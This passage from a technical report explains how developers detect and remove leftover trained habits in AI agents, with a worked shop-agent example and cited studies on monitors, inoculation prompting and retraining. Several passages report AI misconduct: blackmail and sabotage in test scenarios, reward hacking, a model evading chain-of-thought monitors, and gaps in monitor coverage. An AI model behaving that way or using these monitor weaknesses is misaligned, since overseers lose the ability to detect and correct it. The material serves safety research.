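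where α is a positive number. The next token comes from the amplified scores, and the process repeats. Suppose training raised the probability of opening a useless page from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. With α = 3, the amplified probability is about 1%, so a few hundred samples would probably reveal it.

When a developer searches for leftover behaviours by amplifying the difference between a new model and an earlier one, the earlier model has to date from before the reward that taught the habit. If it dates from just before the latest training, both models may open the page equally often, which leaves no difference to amplify. The method also exaggerates everything else learned since the earlier model, so any discovery needs a check against the ordinary, unamplified model.

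Once the developer knows which prompt to test, importance sampling can estimate how often the behaviour occurs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies this method to harmful outputs. In general, the developer samples answers from an altered model that gives the unwanted output more often, then weights each case by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model gives the unwanted output in 1% of answers and the average weight of those answers is 0.003, the real rate is 3 in 100,000. Each estimate covers only one prompt and does not help the developer choose which prompts to test.

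### Whether the search would recognise it

A large sample is of little use if the monitor reading it misses the behaviour. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents rates the severity of each transcript from 0 to 4. In OpenAI's tests, it caught 100% and 99.1% of cases on two benchmarks of deliberate sabotage. On 21 real transcripts that people had rated 3, it gave at least a 3 in 97.6% of attempts, but on 63 borderline transcripts the figure fell to 69%.

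A test more relevant to unsuspected leftovers removed one category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave 95% of severity-3 cases a rating of at least 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. Since OpenAI's staff mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, they would probably have missed more than half of the cases. The company is developing further stages that forward unusual transcripts with lower ratings.

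These tests measure how many known cases a monitor catches, not how many harmless transcripts it flags. In the attempt to have GPT-5.2 pick out tests, the model recognised nearly every one, but it also wrongly flagged 5.4% of real conversations. Real conversations are so numerous that, at this rate, false alarms would far outnumber any tests hidden among them. Many of the false alarms apparently came from users trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

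A search for misalignment will also miss harmless habits, such as using goblin metaphors, because they don't deceive anyone. Comparing wording may work better for these. The developer could have the old and new models answer the same messages, count the words and phrases in each set of replies, and investigate the largest differences. This would reveal a habit that has grown from one model to the next, but finding one that is equally common in both would require a comparison with a model from before the habit began.

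Many of the deception checks depend on a readable chain of thought, which may become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra was also less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when researchers told it to. Other tests suggest that Astra does behave better, but it may have received fewer flags partly because its chain of thought revealed less.

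### Comparing the inside of the network

Developers can also compare the internal activity of an agent and its control. In the shop's case, they would run both models on the same conversations and record the activity at one layer, h for the agent and h′ for the control. The average of h − h′ gives a direction in which the two models differ. They would then read the conversations where the difference is largest, guess what the direction represents, and remove that direction to see whether the suspected behaviour becomes rarer.

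Comparing the agent with a control works best when both models began from the same weights, because their units then largely correspond. Without a control, the developer can compare the agent with an earlier checkpoint, but the difference will include everything that training changed in between. For example, what the shop's agent later learned about refunds would show up along with the discount habit.

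Internal evidence can wrongly suggest that a behaviour remains or that it is gone. The "toxic persona" feature described earlier stayed raised after a correction, but there was no proof that this affected behaviour. The edit by Glass and colleagues remained almost intact even as refusals came back. A suspicious internal difference is therefore best treated as a lead. The developer can follow it up by writing prompts that might bring out the behaviour and counting how often it occurs in the agent and the control. Relearning speed may reveal a trace that such prompts miss, but it also has to be compared with a control.

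## How to remove an obsolete behaviour

If training still rewards a behaviour, every other remedy has to work against that reward, so the developer first needs to find out which part of training favours it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers do this by repeating a training run without the suspected environment and comparing the two models. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a more formal method, trait selection decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

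### Removing the cause

Repairing the reward takes little effort, but it only removes behaviour that lowers the repaired reward, as the coding model's hacking did. If offering codes doesn't lower the reward of the shop's agent, the shop also has to add a penalty for offers, much as a length penalty discourages useless text. In the one-weight model, a penalty of 0.1 per offer lowers the offer rate from 40% to 3% in about 376 updates. The penalty would also discourage offers of valid codes, unless the scoring code can distinguish them from invalid ones.

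Filtering the training data is easy for a distinctive word like "goblin" but unreliable for broader traits. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examines three traits of a Gemini model that had been through supervised fine-tuning only: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, dropping those examples from the training data left the date confusion and the blackmail in place, while keeping the prompts but having a different model write the answers removed both. Negative emotion depended less on which model wrote the answers.

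One possible explanation is that rewriting an example shows the model what to do instead, whereas dropping it teaches the model nothing. Engels and Nanda do not know which of the data left after filtering passed on the traits. If a filter fails, replacing the old model's answers is probably better than continuing to tighten the filter.

The most thorough remedy is to retrain from a checkpoint saved before the reward began. The developer has to pay again for all the training since then and repeat the other release tests, because reinforcement learning won't produce exactly the same model twice. The old behaviour can still return if the developer trains on answers that the affected model wrote, or reuses optimiser state saved after the reward began. A developer who has already built a full control model has done this retraining and could release the control.

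### Training the model to behave differently

In the one-weight model, fine-tuning on examples without the behaviour lowers the offer rate from 40% to 3% in about 34 updates, compared with 376 with the penalty. Extending the change to kinds of conversation not in the examples is harder.

Kutasov and colleagues had this problem with Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes resorted to blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in fictional scenarios. They trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but the misconduct rate fell only from 22% to 15%. They then had the model write its training answers under a system prompt that encouraged ethical reasoning, and deleted that prompt before training. The rate fell to about 3% with the best prompt, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

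Training on cases like the test did not improve the results of separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such cases, had a blackmail rate near zero on the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. After such training, the developer can also no longer use the test to detect the wider problem.

A less similar dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, worked better. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model did better on an audit. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step,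 the misconduct rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one comparison. Making ordinary safety conversations more varied by adding tool definitions and longer system prompts produced a small but significant improvement, even though the model never needed the tools.

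These results are only indirect evidence about vestigial behaviour, because Kutasov and colleagues attribute the misconduct mainly to gaps in safety training, which left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pre-training, and not to an old reward. They do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it.

De la Fuente and Conmy tested the value of reasons in a much simpler case. They trained a small model to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. It boxed 10.3% of those answers. When each training example also stated the rule "I always put my final answer in a box", in slightly different words, it boxed 94.5%. When the examples included a neutral sentence that did not mention boxes instead of the rule, it still boxed 62.5%, and they cannot explain why. Some of the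 benefit of training on reasons may therefore come from something other than the reasons.

They also found that when a different model wrote the explanations, two trained traits became stronger, but the student's scores on hard science questions fell. Explanations in the student's own words preserved more of its ability but produced weaker traits.

Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) is less hopeful. It reports the judgement of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which show that some datasets generalise better than others on a limited set of tests. Kutasov and colleagues had already noticed that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what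 they believe. Training on reasons seems the better choice, but models trained this way still need testing in unfamiliar contexts.

Targeted training also requires fewer resources than it used to. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. In each attempt, the agents trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, and outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, Anthropic says the study did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

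Targeted training can also remove too much. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models to ignore hints such as "I believe the answer is B". They used four methods that teach a model to respond the same way with and without the hint. Correct hints lost much of their influence along with wrong ones. The training also worked much less well when the hint came after the answer options, because in training it had always come before the question. Similarly, the shop's agent could stop offering codes to customers who are entitled to them.

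These methods treat the model's behaviour without the hint as the standard, so they are unsuitable for removing a habit that has spread to ordinary prompts. Gupta and colleagues cite a study in which this kind of training made models that were already flattering more so.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is mainly a form of prevention, because developers use it during the training that would otherwise teach the behaviour. They add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When each example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model still answered in English once the instruction was removed, but often used capitals.

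Tan and colleagues suggest that the request makes the behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. The two-context model shows how this could work. Suppose the shop has to train a new agent on old conversations that contain discount codes. The agent offers codes 2% of the time normally and 95% of the time when the prompt asks for them. Ten updates on the conversations without the request raise the normal rate to more than 80%. With the request, the updates are much smaller, and half of each one goes to a weight that has an effect only when the request is present, so the normal rate rises to only about 3%.

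This could help a developer who wants to reuse an older model's answers. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of Spanish and French answers and added a request for Spanish only to the Spanish ones. The model then answered in French. A developer could add a request for goblin metaphors to old answers that contain them and keep the rest of each answer, though nobody seems to have tested this on a vestigial habit.

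The method also worked on more serious problems. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misconduct that models otherwise learn from insecure code and two other narrow datasets. Anthropic's reward-hacking study used a similar approach in reinforcement learning. Telling the model that hacking was acceptable prevented much of the wider misconduct, but the model still learned to hack. Inoculation can therefore limit how far a behaviour spreads without removing it from the setting that rewards it.

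Wichers and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the more strongly a prompt brings out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it protects against that behaviour afterwards. A developer can therefore compare prompts without a training run for each. If the prompt also brings out the wanted behaviour, the model may fail to learn it.

Some behaviours are hard to elicit with a prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the tested prompts often failed to produce bad medical advice and similar misconduct, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play a villainous advisor. A verbal tic should be easier to request than harmful advice, but a developer may not be able to describe a subtle habit accurately enough to elicit it.

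Inoculated behaviour can also reappear. Tan and colleagues found that a short system prompt about writing code, which they had not used in training, could still bring out broad misconduct. A prompt can revive the behaviour if it puts the model in an internal state close to the one it had in training. A release test therefore has to include prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt as well as ordinary ones.

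### Partial resets and prompts that forbid a behaviour

A full reset would require a language model to repeat its pre-training, so only partial resets are practical, such as moving the weights partway back towards an earlier model. The partial-reset experiments described earlier examined the ability to learn new tasks and the removal of skills and knowledge, not the removal of leftover habits.

In the one-weight model, a partial reset reduces an obsolete behaviour but doesn't remove it. If the promotion raised the offer rate from 2% to 40%, moving the weight halfway back lowers the rate to about 10%. Doing the same to all of a network's weights would also weaken whatever else the agent had learned since the promotion began.

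A habit in a separate adapter is much easier to remove. If the developer has not merged the adapter into the model or trained the model further, deleting the adapter restores the earlier model exactly. This is a good reason to keep short-lived features, such as a seasonal promotion, in their own adapters.

A prompt that forbids a behaviour doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI's instruction about goblins took effect without retraining, but OpenAI also published a command that lets users start Codex without it. The model still has the habit and may show it wherever the instruction is missing. The developer should therefore test the model without the instruction, since a test that includes it measures only how well the model follows the instruction.

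A prompt that forbids the behaviour can also be the first step towards a more lasting fix. The shop could have its agent write replies under an instruction not to offer expired codes, then fine-tune the agent on those replies with the instruction removed. Kutasov and colleagues did this with their ethical prompts.

### How well the fixes last

Gupta and colleagues tested whether their corrections survived 125 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions. In the smaller model, Gemma-2-2B-it, the four methods seemed to lose between 19% and 45% of their improvement. But the uncorrected model also followed hints more after the same fine-tuning. After subtracting this increase, they found that the remaining relapse was within the variation between training runs. In the larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the biggest remaining relapse was 16% of the improvement, and its uncertainty range included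 zero.

Later training can make a corrected behaviour more common without weakening the correction. Comparing the corrected model with an uncorrected one given the same training shows whether this has happened. Suppose a correction lowers the rate of a behaviour from 60% to 20%, and later training raises it to 30%. If the same training raises the uncorrected model's rate from 60% to 70%, the difference between the models is still 40 points. Someone who tested only the corrected model might conclude that the correction had lost a quarter of its effect and repeat it, which would not address the cause.

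The results are less reassuring for types of hints the models had not been trained to ignore. With these hints, some corrected models relapsed more than the original model changed. The ranking of the methods also depended on whether Gupta and colleagues compared percentages or log-odds.

This comparison also does not explain away the 88% loss that de la Fuente and Conmy measured. Their later training used the original model's own answers, which would probably have changed that model very little. How long a correction lasts evidently depends on what the next round of training contains.

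Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents and examples lasted through reinforcement learning, and that the models continued to improve. But this training rewarded harmless behaviour, which supported the correction, so the result does not show that the correction would survive long training on unrelated tasks.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost | How well it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
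| Repair the reward | Later training | Finding the fault | Until a similar fault returns |
| Filter or replace data | What a new model copies | Finding the relevant answers | Filtering may fail from the start |
| Retrain from a checkpoint | All training since the checkpoint | Computing time and repeated tests | Probably best, as no trace remains to revive |
| Fine-tune on examples | Responses similar to the examples | Possible loss of useful behaviour | From little measurable relapse to an 88% loss |
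| Train on reasons | A wider range of responses | Writing good explanations | Lasted through supportive reinforcement learning |
| Inoculation prompting | Where the model shows the behaviour | Little, but it comes before the habit forms | Related prompts can revive the behaviour |
| Unlearning | Specific outputs or internal activity | Possible damage to other abilities | Further training often brings the target back |
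| Distil into a fresh network | All the weights | Training a new model | Slow to return in small models |
| Forbid it in the prompt | Only the prompt | Almost nothing | As long as the prompt is present |

### A release check for one retired reward

Suppose the shop has retired its discount reward and wants to release an updated agent. It could go through these steps:

1. List what the discount reward influenced and what else it favoured, using the records and old scoring code described earlier. (Evidence: comparing the scores of old answers exposed the goblin reward.)
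2. Set limits before testing. The agent may offer expired codes at most one percentage point more often than the control, and valid codes at most three points less often. (Judgement.)
3. Build the control from a checkpoint saved before the promotion. (Evidence: without a comparison model, Gupta and colleagues would have overestimated the relapse.)
4. Test both models without any instruction that forbids codes. Use ordinary conversations, conversations that name the promotion, and conversations in which the customer is due a valid loyalty code. (Evidence for varying the context; judgement for choosing these three.)
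5. Check whether any current reward still favours expired codes, and repair it if so. (Evidence: models exploit whichever faults remain open.)
6. Fine-tune the agent on replies that explain why the old code no longer works. (Evidence that reasons helped in other tasks; judgement that they will help here.)
7. Test again with new conversations that differ from the training examples. (Evidence: good results on test-like cases may not carry over to other situations.)
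8. Put the agent and the control through the next planned round of training, and repeat the tests. (Evidence that corrections can fade; judgement about how much training is enough.)

The numbers in the table are invented. The first two columns show how often each agent offers an expired code, and the last shows how often it offers a valid one.

| Reading | Ordinary conversations | Promotion named | Valid code due |
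|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3% | 4% | 90% |
| Agent before the fix | 25% | 60% | 92% |
| Agent after the first fix | 3% | 12% | 55% |
| Agent after the second fix | 3% | 4% | 89% |
| Control after the next training | 5% | 6% | 89% |
| Agent after the next training | 5% | 6% | 88% |

The first fix would have passed a test that used only ordinary conversations. The other columns show that the agent still offers too many expired codes when customers name the promotion and no longer offers many valid ones. For the second fix, the shop adds examples of both situations. This might work less well in practice, because when Gupta and colleagues tried to make their correction depend on whether the hint was right, they mostly weakened it.

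After the next round of training, the agent offers expired codes slightly more often, but so does the control. The agent therefore passes the check for the old reward, and the shop should look for the cause of the rise in the new training. To distinguish a rate of 4% from one of 3% with 80% probability, the shop needs about 5,300 conversations per model in each group. If it can run only a few hundred, it should set a looser limit and record that the check could miss a small remnant of the old behaviour.

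This check covers one behaviour that the shop already suspects. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests for known risks with monitoring, simulated deployment and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke misconduct. The shop could use some of these methods to look for effects of the discount reward that it did not think to list.
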